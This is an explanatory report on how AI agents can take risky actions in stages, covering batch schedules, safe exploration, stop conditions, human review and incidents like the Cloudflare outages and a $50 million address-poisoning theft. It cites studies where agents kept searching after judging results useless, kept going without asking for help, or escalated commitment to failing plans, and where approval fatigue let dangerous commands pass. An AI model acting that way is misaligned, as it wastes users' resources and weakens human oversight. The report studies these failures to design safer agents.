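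The rule also works only if the emails sent so far are a fair sample of the rest. If the agent starts with the newest customers, they may all be on other tariffs, and even 10,000 clean emails would show nothing about the old one. Choosing customers at random avoids this problem. If the agent knows how the customers differ, it can do better still. If the company has 20 tariffs, for example, the agent could email one customer on each and find any error that affects a whole tariff within 20 emails. If it emailed 1,000 customers at random, it would miss the error on the old tariff more than a third of the time.

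### Equal or growing batches

The agent can keep its batches the same size or make them larger as evidence accumulates. The table compares four schedules. It assumes that somebody finds any wrong email in a batch before the next batch goes out, and that the agent then stops.

| Schedule | Number of batches | Wrong emails sent if all are wrong | Average wrong emails sent if one in 1,000 is wrong | Largest batch |
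|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1 | 50,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Equal batches of 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| Start with 100 and double | 9 | 100 | 1.5 | 24,500 |
| Start with 10 and multiply by ten | 5 | 10 | 4.3 | 38,890 |

Doubling the batch size does slightly better than equal batches against both errors, and needs eight pauses instead of 49. A universal error shows up in the small early batches, before it does much harm. An error that doesn't show up there is probably rare, so it can do only limited harm in the next batch.

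The rule of three can be used to decide how fast the batches grow. If no email so far has been wrong and the next batch is as large as everything already sent, that batch will probably contain at most about three wrong emails, whether it has 1,000 emails or 20,000. If each batch is instead ten times the size of the one before, the next batch is about nine times everything already sent and could contain about 27 wrong emails. The company can choose the growth rate based on how many wrong emails it would tolerate in one step.

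Growing batches are riskier when an error starts late. Suppose someone edits the price list after the agent has sent 25,500 correct emails. With doubling, the agent sends 24,500 wrong ones before the next check, whereas with equal batches it sends 1,000. A compromise is to double the batch size up to a maximum of 5,000 and then keep it there. This takes 15 batches and limits a late error to 5,000 wrong emails. Software companies often release new versions in growing stages and face the same risk if conditions change partway through.

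### Expanding from a known safe starting point

In the schedules above, a larger batch only means more emails of the same kind. But an agent may also raise the intensity of an action, such as the load on a server or how fast it sends emails, and the higher level can cause harm that the lower one didn't. Researchers study this problem as *safe exploration*, which means learning about unfamiliar options without trying any that fall below a safety limit.

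*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that gradually expands the set of options known to be safe. One of its applications is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns help recovery and others could cause pain. A doctor can start with a few safe patterns and try similar ones, and each safe result can show that a few more patterns are safe.

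SafeOpt needs a safety limit *h*, at least one option that is known to be safe, and a number *L* that limits how quickly results can change from one option to another. If a tested option gives a result *f*, then an option at distance *d* from it is safe when:

*f* − *L* × *d* ≥ *h*

Suppose the electricity company wants at least 90 per cent of its emails to reach customers' inboxes, and 98 per cent do when the agent sends 1,000 an hour. Assume that this share falls by at most one percentage point for every extra 500 emails an hour. The agent has eight points to spare, so it can safely go up to 5,000 an hour. If 96 per cent arrive at 5,000, it has six points to spare and can go up to 8,000. If 92 per cent arrive at 8,000, it can go up to 9,000. The steps shrink from 4,000 to 3,000 to 1,000 as the agent approaches the limit.

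Measurements vary by chance, so SafeOpt uses the bottom of a confidence range instead of the measured result to decide whether an option is safe. It calculates the range with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar options usually have similar results. Among the options established as safe that might be the best or might show that further options are safe, it tries the one with the widest confidence range.

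Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, every option SafeOpt tries is safe. After enough trials, it also finds an option close to the best one it could have reached safely. It may never find the best option overall. If a much better sending speed lies beyond a range of unsafe ones, a method that only extends from known results can't show that that speed is safe.

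The guarantee fails if the results change suddenly. Suppose the email provider blocks anyone who sends more than 6,000 emails an hour. The test at 5,000 would still appear to show that 8,000 was safe, so the agent would try 8,000, and the share of emails arriving would fall to zero. The error would come from the assumption about *L*, not from the agent's calculation.

Choosing a much larger *L* doesn't solve the problem. The settings are 500 emails an hour apart. If the agent allows for a fall of 96 percentage points from one setting to the next, its initial eight spare points let it add only about 40 emails an hour, so it can't reach the next setting and never leaves its starting speed. The agent would do better to look up the provider's limit.

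*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* describes *L* as a critical extra setting that somebody has to choose, and proposes a method that judges safety directly from the Gaussian process. This removes the need to guess *L*, but the model still assumes some regularity, so an unexpected block could make it fail too. The assumption does not apply to some choices. For example, two wallet addresses that differ by one character may belong to different people, so a successful test of one is no evidence about the other.

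SafeOpt also assumes that trying one option doesn't change the results of later ones. Sui and colleagues accept this restriction in return for a simpler algorithm and a stronger guarantee. In the email example, sending 5,000 an hour might damage the company's reputation with the provider, so that even 1,000 an hour, which used to be safe, no longer works.

### Why an agent can't try everything

SafeOpt gives up on options that it can't reach safely, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that never give up on any option. These agents are reinforcement learners, programs that learn from experience which actions earn a reward. Unlike much of the theory about such programs, the paper doesn't assume that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

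They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if its performance eventually approaches the best available from its current position, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses any lasting opportunity to destroy itself. They chose this word because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that point. The proof assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment offers near-perfect rewards forever.

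An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every possible world can never permanently stop trying any action. If it stops after a million attempts without benefit, its experience is still consistent with a world in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever, and in that world it would miss the reward by never trying again. But if each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, the batch formula gives a 63 per cent chance of destruction after 1,000 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after 3,000, and destruction becomes certain with unlimited attempts.

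Even asymptotic optimality is a modest standard, because it compares the agent only with what is possible from its current position. An agent in a trap where its actions make no difference counts as optimal, since no other agent could do better there.

The theorem shows that an agent has to leave some possibilities untested to stay out of traps. It doesn't mean that any particular agent will destroy itself, because no real agent runs forever or needs to do well in every conceivable world. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it is also best on average to stop testing. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, unless it is a dud that always gives 0. The agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that it is a dud, and values each step's reward 10 per cent less than the previous one's.

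Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to one in 103. Trying again later is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should stick with the action that gives a reward of 0.5. The value-of-information rule leads to the same choice, since another trial is no longer worth the reward the agent would give up.

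Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. As it learns, it defers to the mentor less often, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best possible course of action, and it is only as safe as the mentor, who should know the task well.

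A company could instead let the agent explore and have a person veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the person can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes less. But they suspect that in complex environments, people may fail to see the danger in an unfamiliar plan they would never have carried out themselves. Letting an experienced employee choose the first few sending speeds may therefore be safer than asking them to approve speeds the agent proposes.

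### Leaving time for harm to appear

Splitting an action into small steps helps only if the results of one step arrive before the next. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails every ten minutes, and the first complaint about a wrong date arrives after an hour. By then the error has reached at least 6,000 customers instead of 1,000. If complaints take a day, all 50,000 emails will have been sent, because the whole schedule takes just over eight hours. The agent therefore needs an *observation window*, a pause after each step to check for bad effects, which must last at least as long as those effects take to appear.

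A drug trial in London on 13 March 2006 showed how dangerous it can be to leave too little time between steps. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that immune cells called T cells normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them with only one. Staff gave the men the drug minutes apart, before the first man had shown a reaction.

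All six became severely ill. The drug caused a "cytokine storm", a flood of the chemical signals that drive inflammation. According to *Immunopathogenesis and treatment of cytokine storm in COVID-19*, one of these signals rose within an hour, and within a few hours the men had serious complications, including kidney and respiratory failure. *Living in LALA land?* reports that some of them suffered permanent injury.

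Because the drug harmed everyone who received it, one volunteer would have been enough to reveal the danger. If the staff had waited until the next day to treat the second man, they would very probably have spared the other five. But waiting would not have protected the first man, because the starting dose was too high.

The researchers had calculated that dose as a fraction of the amount they expected, from animal results, to be harmless. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, calls this calculation dangerously wrong and suggests that a subtle difference between the human and primate versions of the drug's target may explain why. The primates had also released small amounts of cytokines, which the review considers a reason for more caution. In SafeOpt's terms, the starting point was wrongly taken to be safe, and a careful schedule for later steps can't correct that.

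A trial in Rennes, France, failed in a different way in January 2016. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme called FAAH. According to *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016), the researchers first gave volunteers single doses, gradually increasing them to 100 mg, without any serious reaction. They then tested repeated daily doses. The lower ones caused no serious reactions, but six people on the highest repeated dose had serious reactions after five or six days. *Elevated Brain Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase Induces Depressive-Like Phenotypes in Rodent Models* reports that one participant died and five were hospitalised.

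The Rennes trial increased the dose in stages, but the single doses could not show what several days of treatment would do. After the first day, each new dose entered a body that earlier doses might already have changed, and SafeOpt assumes that this doesn't happen. An agent can make a similar mistake with payment reminders. A customer who tolerates one may block the company after the sixth, so an agent that tests a single reminder learns little about the effect of sending one every day.

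The groups in such trials are also too small to detect less common reactions. If six volunteers take a dose without harm, the drug could still cause a reaction in up to 39 per cent of people, by the exact version of the rule of three. The researchers also could not rely on the safety record of similar drugs. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm, and that American and European regulators concluded that the injuries came from effects specific to BIA 10-2474.

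The animal tests gave some warning. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that animals died in tests to find the highest tolerable dose, and that animals showed signs of weakness and poor coordination even below the toxic dose. But those tests deliberately raised the dose, so the deaths alone were weak evidence that the human doses were dangerous.

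Waiting a day between volunteers would not have helped much in the Rennes trial, because the harm took several days to appear. The others would probably have been spared if one volunteer had completed the full course at the highest dose before anyone else began it. If the harm comes from repetition, the observation window has to start after the full course.

In 2017, after the Rennes trial, the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on early trials, which had concentrated on the first doses given to humans, to cover repeated doses as well. Under the revised guideline, researchers should also review the results so far before moving to a higher dose.

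### Limits for new trading algorithms

European law requires investment firms to limit the first steps of their trading algorithms. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, now numbered 2017/589, a firm must set limits before it deploys an algorithm. These limits must cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its "strategy positions", and the number of trading venues it sends orders to.

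The limits work best together. Suppose a firm lets a new trading agent buy one company's shares on one exchange, in up to 100 orders a day of at most $1,000 each. The agent could build up a holding of $100,000 in a day. If the firm also limits the holding to $20,000, and the agent can't borrow or bet on falling prices, the firm can lose at most $20,000 on the shares the agent holds at any one time. The agent could still lose more by buying and selling repeatedly. If it lost an average of 1 per cent per order, 100 orders of $1,000 would lose $1,000 a day, which is one reason to limit the number of orders too.

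These limits cap the firm's exposure but don't show whether the algorithm works, so the regulation's introductory text calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring to let firms confirm that the algorithm performs as expected in a real market. This applies even to algorithms that have already succeeded on another trading venue.

Article 8 is still in force. Better Regulation's *Article 8 Controlled deployment of algorithms* lists it as applicable since 3 January 2018, with no known changes. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing to help national authorities supervise algorithmic trading. The briefing treats the regulation itself as binding. In the copy published by AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, ESMA notes that the regulation doesn't specifically address AI and recommends that firms and supervisors take the use of AI into account.

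The briefing also covers the "hard blocks" that firms must have to stop any order above a set size, including those from established algorithms. Traders should not be able to get around these blocks by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

Article 8 leaves firms to decide how low the first limits should be, how fast to raise them, and what evidence they need before doing so. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, examined how a sample of trading firms complied with the UK version of the regulation. A summary by the law firm Katten, *FCA findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls*, reports that firms generally introduced algorithms cautiously and in phases, with pilot trades and approval from senior staff. But some hadn't formally documented the process, and it wasn't clear who was responsible for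 it.

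## Deciding when to advance, stop or ask a person

After each step, an agent has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the next one, which depends on what it could gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that an action goes wrong, *G* the gain if it goes right and *L* the loss if it goes wrong. If holding back is worth nothing, acting is better on average when:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

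Rearranging this gives the commit threshold:

*p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

For the payout, the threshold is 500 ÷ 100,500, or about 0.5 per cent. The agent should hold while the risk is at its initial 2 per cent and pay once a successful test transfer has reduced it to 0.10 per cent.

If the gain stays at $500, the threshold falls as the stake rises.

| Loss if the action goes wrong | Highest acceptable chance of error |
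|---|---|
| $1,000 | 33% |
| $10,000 | 4.8% |
| $100,000 | 0.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.05% |

If the discount grew in proportion to the invoice, the threshold would stay at 0.5 per cent. But a company that couldn't survive losing $1 million should set a lower threshold, because the formula is based only on the average result.

The gain, *G*, includes any harm that acting avoids. When a $3,000 delivery depends on paying tonight, *G* rises to $3,500 and the threshold to about 3.4 per cent, so paying at a 2 per cent chance of error was the least bad choice in the earlier example.

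### Deciding after every result

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, a method for deciding after each result whether to accept, reject or keep testing.

Suppose an agent is correcting a company's customer records, and a clerk checks each correction before the agent makes the next. The company would let the agent continue unchecked if 1 per cent of its corrections were wrong, but not if 10 per cent were. After each check, the test divides the probability of the results so far at a 10 per cent error rate by their probability at a 1 per cent error rate.

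The ratio starts at 1. Each correct result divides it by 1.1, because a correct result has a probability of 0.90 at the higher error rate and 0.99 at the lower one. Each wrong result multiplies it by 10 (0.10 ÷ 0.01). If the company accepts about a 5 per cent risk of each kind of mistake, Wald's limits are 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) and 1/19 (about 0.053). The agent stops if the ratio reaches the upper limit and advances if it reaches the lower one.

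| Results | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 corrections right | 0.39 | Keep testing |
| 11th wrong | 3.9 | Keep testing |
| Next six right | 2.2 | Keep testing |
| 18th wrong | 21.8 | Stop |

Without any errors, the agent could have advanced after 31 corrections. With one early error, it would have needed 56 correct ones.

The limits can also come from the commit threshold. The payout's odds of error start at 1 to 49, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 200, so the agent needs evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of about four. A successful test transfer is enough, since it cuts them by a factor of about 20.

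Wald's limits allow for a check after every result, but an ordinary significance test assumes a single check at the end of a fixed sample. Suppose an agent compares two checkout pages that work equally well, using a test with a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If it repeats the test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14 per cent. With ten checks it is about 19 per cent, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference.

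### When silence counts as a pass

An agent often gets no explicit result and has to interpret the absence of complaints. Suppose a software update has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and nobody reports a problem during the observation window. If a fault would have led to a report 95 per cent of the time, the silence lowers the chance of a fault to about 0.6 per cent. If a fault would have led to a report only half the time, the chance is still about 5 per cent. If reports can't arrive before the window closes, it remains 10 per cent.

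A lack of error reports can be a sign of failure, since a crashed computer may be unable to send one. An agent that releases an update should therefore count the computers that report good health, and treat missing health reports as a reason to wait.

### Two Cloudflare outages

Software companies make these decisions whenever they release a new version in stages. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, released its software this way in 2025. But it sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, and two of them caused outages less than three weeks apart.

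On 18 November 2025, engineers at Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A query then began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, and that software failed across the network. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic did not return to normal until 14:30.

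Cloudflare updated the database gradually, which made the fault harder to recognise. Its systems rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the new file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the database. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. With a quarter of the database updated, there would have been about an 18 per cent chance of six good files in a row, so the fault could have stayed hidden for half an hour.

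On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a second change, which reached the whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), the second change triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic.

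Cloudflare had often used the same kind of switch, but never on this type of rule, so its earlier successes were weak evidence that the switch would work this time. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change went out. If engineers had sent the change to a small part of the network and waited five minutes, they would probably have found the problem there, provided the alerts could detect errors on so few machines.

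Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan for the company to release configuration changes the way it releases software. Before a release, each team has to define which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release will expand, and what to do if a stage fails. New software goes first to employees' own traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans.

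In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. Its new system, Snapstone, releases a configuration change gradually, monitors the network's health, and rolls the change back automatically if there is a problem. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The company says only that "most" internal configuration changes now go out gradually.

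### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, a computer security company, had a similar gap in July 2024. It released new versions of its software in stages, beginning with its own machines, but did not stage updates to its detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes an update that went out at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew it at 05:27.

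CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. All the earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and the software crashed trying to read the missing value.

CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test, an automatic validator and four earlier successful releases. The stress test and the releases would have succeeded with or without the fault, so they were no evidence that the 21st value would work. The validator wrongly assumed that the software supplied all 21 values.

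A staged release would very probably have revealed the fault, because the crash came as soon as Windows sent the next notification of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rules in stages, waiting after each stage to collect data. Withdrawing the faulty update protected computers that hadn't received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

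### When a fix can't wait

Both companies had a reason to release updates quickly, since a security fix becomes less useful the longer it is delayed. Cloudflare updates its bot detection every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly, and CrowdStrike designed its rule updates to respond to new threats.

Suppose attacks cost a company's customers $10,000 for each hour that a flaw stays open. The fix has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage, which would cost $5 million if it affected the whole network. Releasing the fix everywhere at once therefore has an expected loss of $50,000. If the company first tries it on 1 per cent of its servers for ten minutes, and the trial catches nine faults in ten, the expected loss is about $7,100, including $1,650 from attacks during the delay. Waiting a full day before releasing it to the rest would cost about $238,000 in attacks alone.

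A short first stage is best here. Releasing everywhere at once would be better only if attacks cost more than about $270,000 an hour. Cloudflare says it rarely needs near-instant releases. In December, it gradually released the urgent protection against the React flaw, and the change that caused the outage only turned off a testing tool.

### A rule, the agent's confidence or a person

A company can use a fixed rule, the agent's stated confidence or a person's judgement to decide when the agent may advance. A fixed rule is predictable and takes little effort to apply, but it covers only the situations foreseen by the people who wrote it.

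The agent's confidence can guide this decision only if its estimates are accurate. By the rule of three, a company would need about 600 payouts at a given confidence level, all correct, to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate at that level was at most 0.5 per cent. Few companies have such a record, and in experiments, models' stated confidence did not track whether an action was safe.

Even an agent that judges the evidence correctly may not act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions. When the surrounding software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of them right.

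Telling the agents to answer after five useless results worked only partly at best. When the software enforced the same rule by leaving them no option but to answer, success with a broken tool rose for every model. Most of the models were small, and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes stopped in response to the evidence without a rule. But the experiment gives companies a good reason to put stop conditions in the software that runs the agent, not only in its instructions.

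Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found a similar problem in coding agents. They blocked repair tasks in ways that only outside help could fix, such as making files read-only. In 98.6 per cent of these runs, the agent collected enough evidence to recognise that it needed help, but in about a third it continued until it ran out of steps. Giving the agents a tool for asking a person reduced the share that ran out of steps from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The effect varied, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool.

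### When to ask a person, and approval fatigue

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for an agent whose confidence is accurate. The agent should ask a person when the chance of error is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $20 and a wrong payout costs $100,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.02 per cent. This includes the payout after a successful test, even though its 0.10 per cent chance of error is already below the commit threshold. A reviewer who always spotted a wrong address would prevent an average loss of $100 on that payout.

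This rule assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability in its calculation, which can reverse the decision. A reviewer who caught only 10 per cent of wrong addresses would save $10 on average, less than the review costs.

Reviewers can be unreliable when they have to approve too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

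Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing approval requests with the classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

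Other evidence points to fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general trend towards leniency doesn't explain the rise. The drop in effort is consistent with less careful inspection, though reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust.

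People also approve actions they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information about what the command would do.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. In its model, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. Anthropic's data offers some support for asking fewer and larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections may be requests for a better plan, but they show that people are reading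 the plans.

For the payout, a company could let the agent send a test transfer on its own and ask a person only before the full payment. The request should show the destination, the amount, the test result and anything still uncertain.

### The pull to continue

People sometimes put more money into a failing project because of what they have already spent. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*. If language models have the same tendency, an agent that has completed several steps may be too willing to take the next one.

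Money already spent shouldn't affect the decision. Suppose the payout agent has spent $300 on tests, and the chance of a wrong address is still 1 per cent. Paying would lose about $505 on average, and the $300 is gone whether or not the agent pays.

The evidence that models escalate commitment is mixed. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test in which an executive splits $20 million between two divisions of a company. The model gave the division it had first invested in an average of $4.65 million if that investment had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. It gave a failing division slightly more when a predecessor had made the first investment, which is the opposite of what escalation theory predicts.

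The result changed when two instances of the model decided together. When they were equals, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one only advised the other. In another version, Barkett and colleagues asked the model to play an executive whose reputation and personal finances depended on a failing division. It gave that division 69 per cent of the money on average, but this may show only that it played the role well, since such an executive would have selfish reasons to favour the division.

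Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no effect of past spending in any condition, but tested only one model, gpt-oss-120B, for this effect. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task in which people tend to stay with goals they should abandon. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people, and GPT-5 persisted more.

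Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a record of ten earlier search steps that either followed a dead end or covered neutral material of about the same length. The dead-end record made eight of nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, but Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell from 87 per cent with the neutral record to 23.5 per cent with the dead-end one.

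Describing the earlier work in the record as the agent's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference. People, by contrast, escalate most when they feel responsible for the first decision. The models may simply tend to continue the work in the record. If so, handing the whole record to a second agent wouldn't help much. A company could instead give a fresh agent only the test results and the stop conditions and ask it whether to advance, although Xiao and Yu didn't test this remedy.

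Continuing with an imperfect plan can also be right. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent whose plan partly breaks while other people are relying on it. Changing the plan burdens them, so the agent may do best to continue with a plan it wouldn't choose if starting again. The agent should consider these future burdens, as in the half-finished migration, but ignore the resources it has already used.

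### Writing the stop conditions first

A company should write the stop conditions before the first step, while there are no results to bias the choice. If it decides what share of emails must arrive only after seeing that 96 per cent did, it may easily settle on 95 so that the agent can continue. Software can also enforce the conditions once they are written.

For the electricity company's 50,000 emails, the conditions might be:

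1. The agent advances if a program finds no wrong prices in the batch and at least 97 per cent of the emails arrive.
2. It stops if the program finds any wrong price, if fewer than 90 per cent of the emails arrive, or if two or more customers report the same error.
3. It waits 24 hours after each batch, and starts the wait again if the delivery reports are missing.
4. If neither the first nor the second condition applies after two waits, it holds the remaining emails and asks a named manager.

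The fourth condition covers evidence that stays inconclusive, which can also happen in Wald's test. If the agent's true error rate were about 4 per cent, the ratio would not tend to move towards either limit, and the test could go on for a long time. The company therefore needs to cap the number of results and decide in advance what the agent does when it reaches the cap.

Another probe helps only if it can detect something that the earlier ones missed. If an impostor has confirmed one test transfer, the agent learns nothing from four more confirmations by the same person. It would do better to call a contact listed in an old contract.

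The person an agent asks may not answer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the agent falls back on a safe default. Which default is safe depends on the task. The payout agent should keep the money where it is, and a server that can't read its new configuration file should keep using the old one. An agent halfway through a data migration may do less harm by finishing than by stopping, so its company should make sure before the migration starts that a reviewer will be available.

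## Making sure the full action is the one that was tested

Once the evidence meets the commit threshold, the agent still has to carry out the action it tested. Even if the probe gave a true result, the agent can lose the money if it changes a detail or the facts change before the full action.

### A successful test and a $50 million loss

On 19 December 2025, a cryptocurrency trader withdrew about $50 million in USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether, from the Binance exchange to send to an address the trader had paid before. The trader had made fourteen payments to that address since December 2023, totaling about $400 million, and had always sent 50 USDT first as a test. Bitquery's *Address poisoning on Ethereum* reconstructs the fifteenth payment from blockchain records.

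| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:06 | The trader sends 50 USDT to the correct address |
| 15:10 | A thief's program adds a transfer of zero USDT to the trader's history, apparently from the trader to a lookalike address |
| 15:20 | The lookalike address sends the trader half a cent |
| 15:32 | The trader sends 49,999,950 USDT to the lookalike address |
| 16:01 | The thief swaps the money for DAI, a stablecoin that nobody can freeze |

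The correct address starts with 0xbaf4 and the thief's starts with 0xbaff, but both end with f8b5. Wallet software often shows only the first and last few characters. ForkLog's *Investor Loses Nearly $50 Million in Address Poisoning Attack* (2025) reported that the trader copied the thief's address from the wallet's transaction history.

In *address poisoning*, a thief generates random addresses until one resembles an address that the victim has paid. Finding a match as close as this one takes about three seconds on a gaming graphics card. The thief then has to get the address into the victim's transaction history. With many tokens on Ethereum, anyone can record a transfer of zero tokens from someone else's wallet, so the false entry looked like a payment the trader had made.

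The test showed that the address starting with 0xbaf4 could receive USDT, but the trader sent the main payment to an address that nobody had tested. The test added little information, because the correct address had already worked fourteen times, and it gave the thief a new payment to imitate. Most of the money went into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency goes, that evening. The trader offered the thief $1 million for returning 98 per cent of the money, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto Trader Suffers $50 million Loss Following Address Poisoning Attack* (2025).

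Other people have made the same mistake. In August 2026, a false entry appeared twelve seconds after another user's test payment of about 115 USDT, and thirteen minutes later the user sent almost $40,000 to the fake address. In May 2024, somebody sent about $70 million in WBTC, a token that follows the price of Bitcoin, to a lookalike address about an hour after making a small payment to the right one, though the thief later returned the money. Dau, Nguyen and colleagues think the small payment may have been a test (*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, 2026).

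*Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured the fraud on the Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain blockchains between July 2022 and June 2024. The researchers found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. Only 6,633 payments went to a fake address, but they cost the victims at least $83.8 million. The true total is higher, because the study counted only payments in a few stablecoins, which leaves out the loss of May 2024. One victim sent almost $2 million to a fake address and then another $2 million about two minutes later.

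Thieves mostly choose wallets that pay often, move large sums and hold large balances. A company's payout agent would probably use such a wallet.

Payments can also go to the wrong address without any fraud. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 payments, worth $5.5 million in total, in which the sender had probably entered the address incorrectly. More than 20 characters matched the intended address, which is more than a thief could feasibly produce, and nobody ever moved the money.

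### Building the payment from the tested record

Software can easily compare all 40 characters of an address, but this helps only if it compares the new address with the tested one. Suppose the payout agent completes its test and then gets the address for the $100,000 transfer from the wallet's latest outgoing transfer. If a thief has since added a zero-value transfer to their own address, the agent will copy that address instead of the tested one.

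Even a small chance of this mistake can cancel the benefit of the test. In the earlier example, testing before paying was worth about $365. If the agent picks a wrong address after one in 1,000 successful tests, that value falls to about $267. At about one in 270, it falls to zero, and the agent might as well hold the payment.

The agent should therefore reuse the tested payment details for the full payout. Before the test, the company's software can save the supplier's address, chain and token in a record. The agent starts the test by giving the record's number, and the software marks the record as tested once the supplier has returned the money. For the full payout, the payment tool accepts only the number of a tested record and an amount. The model never types an address, so it can't substitute one from the history.

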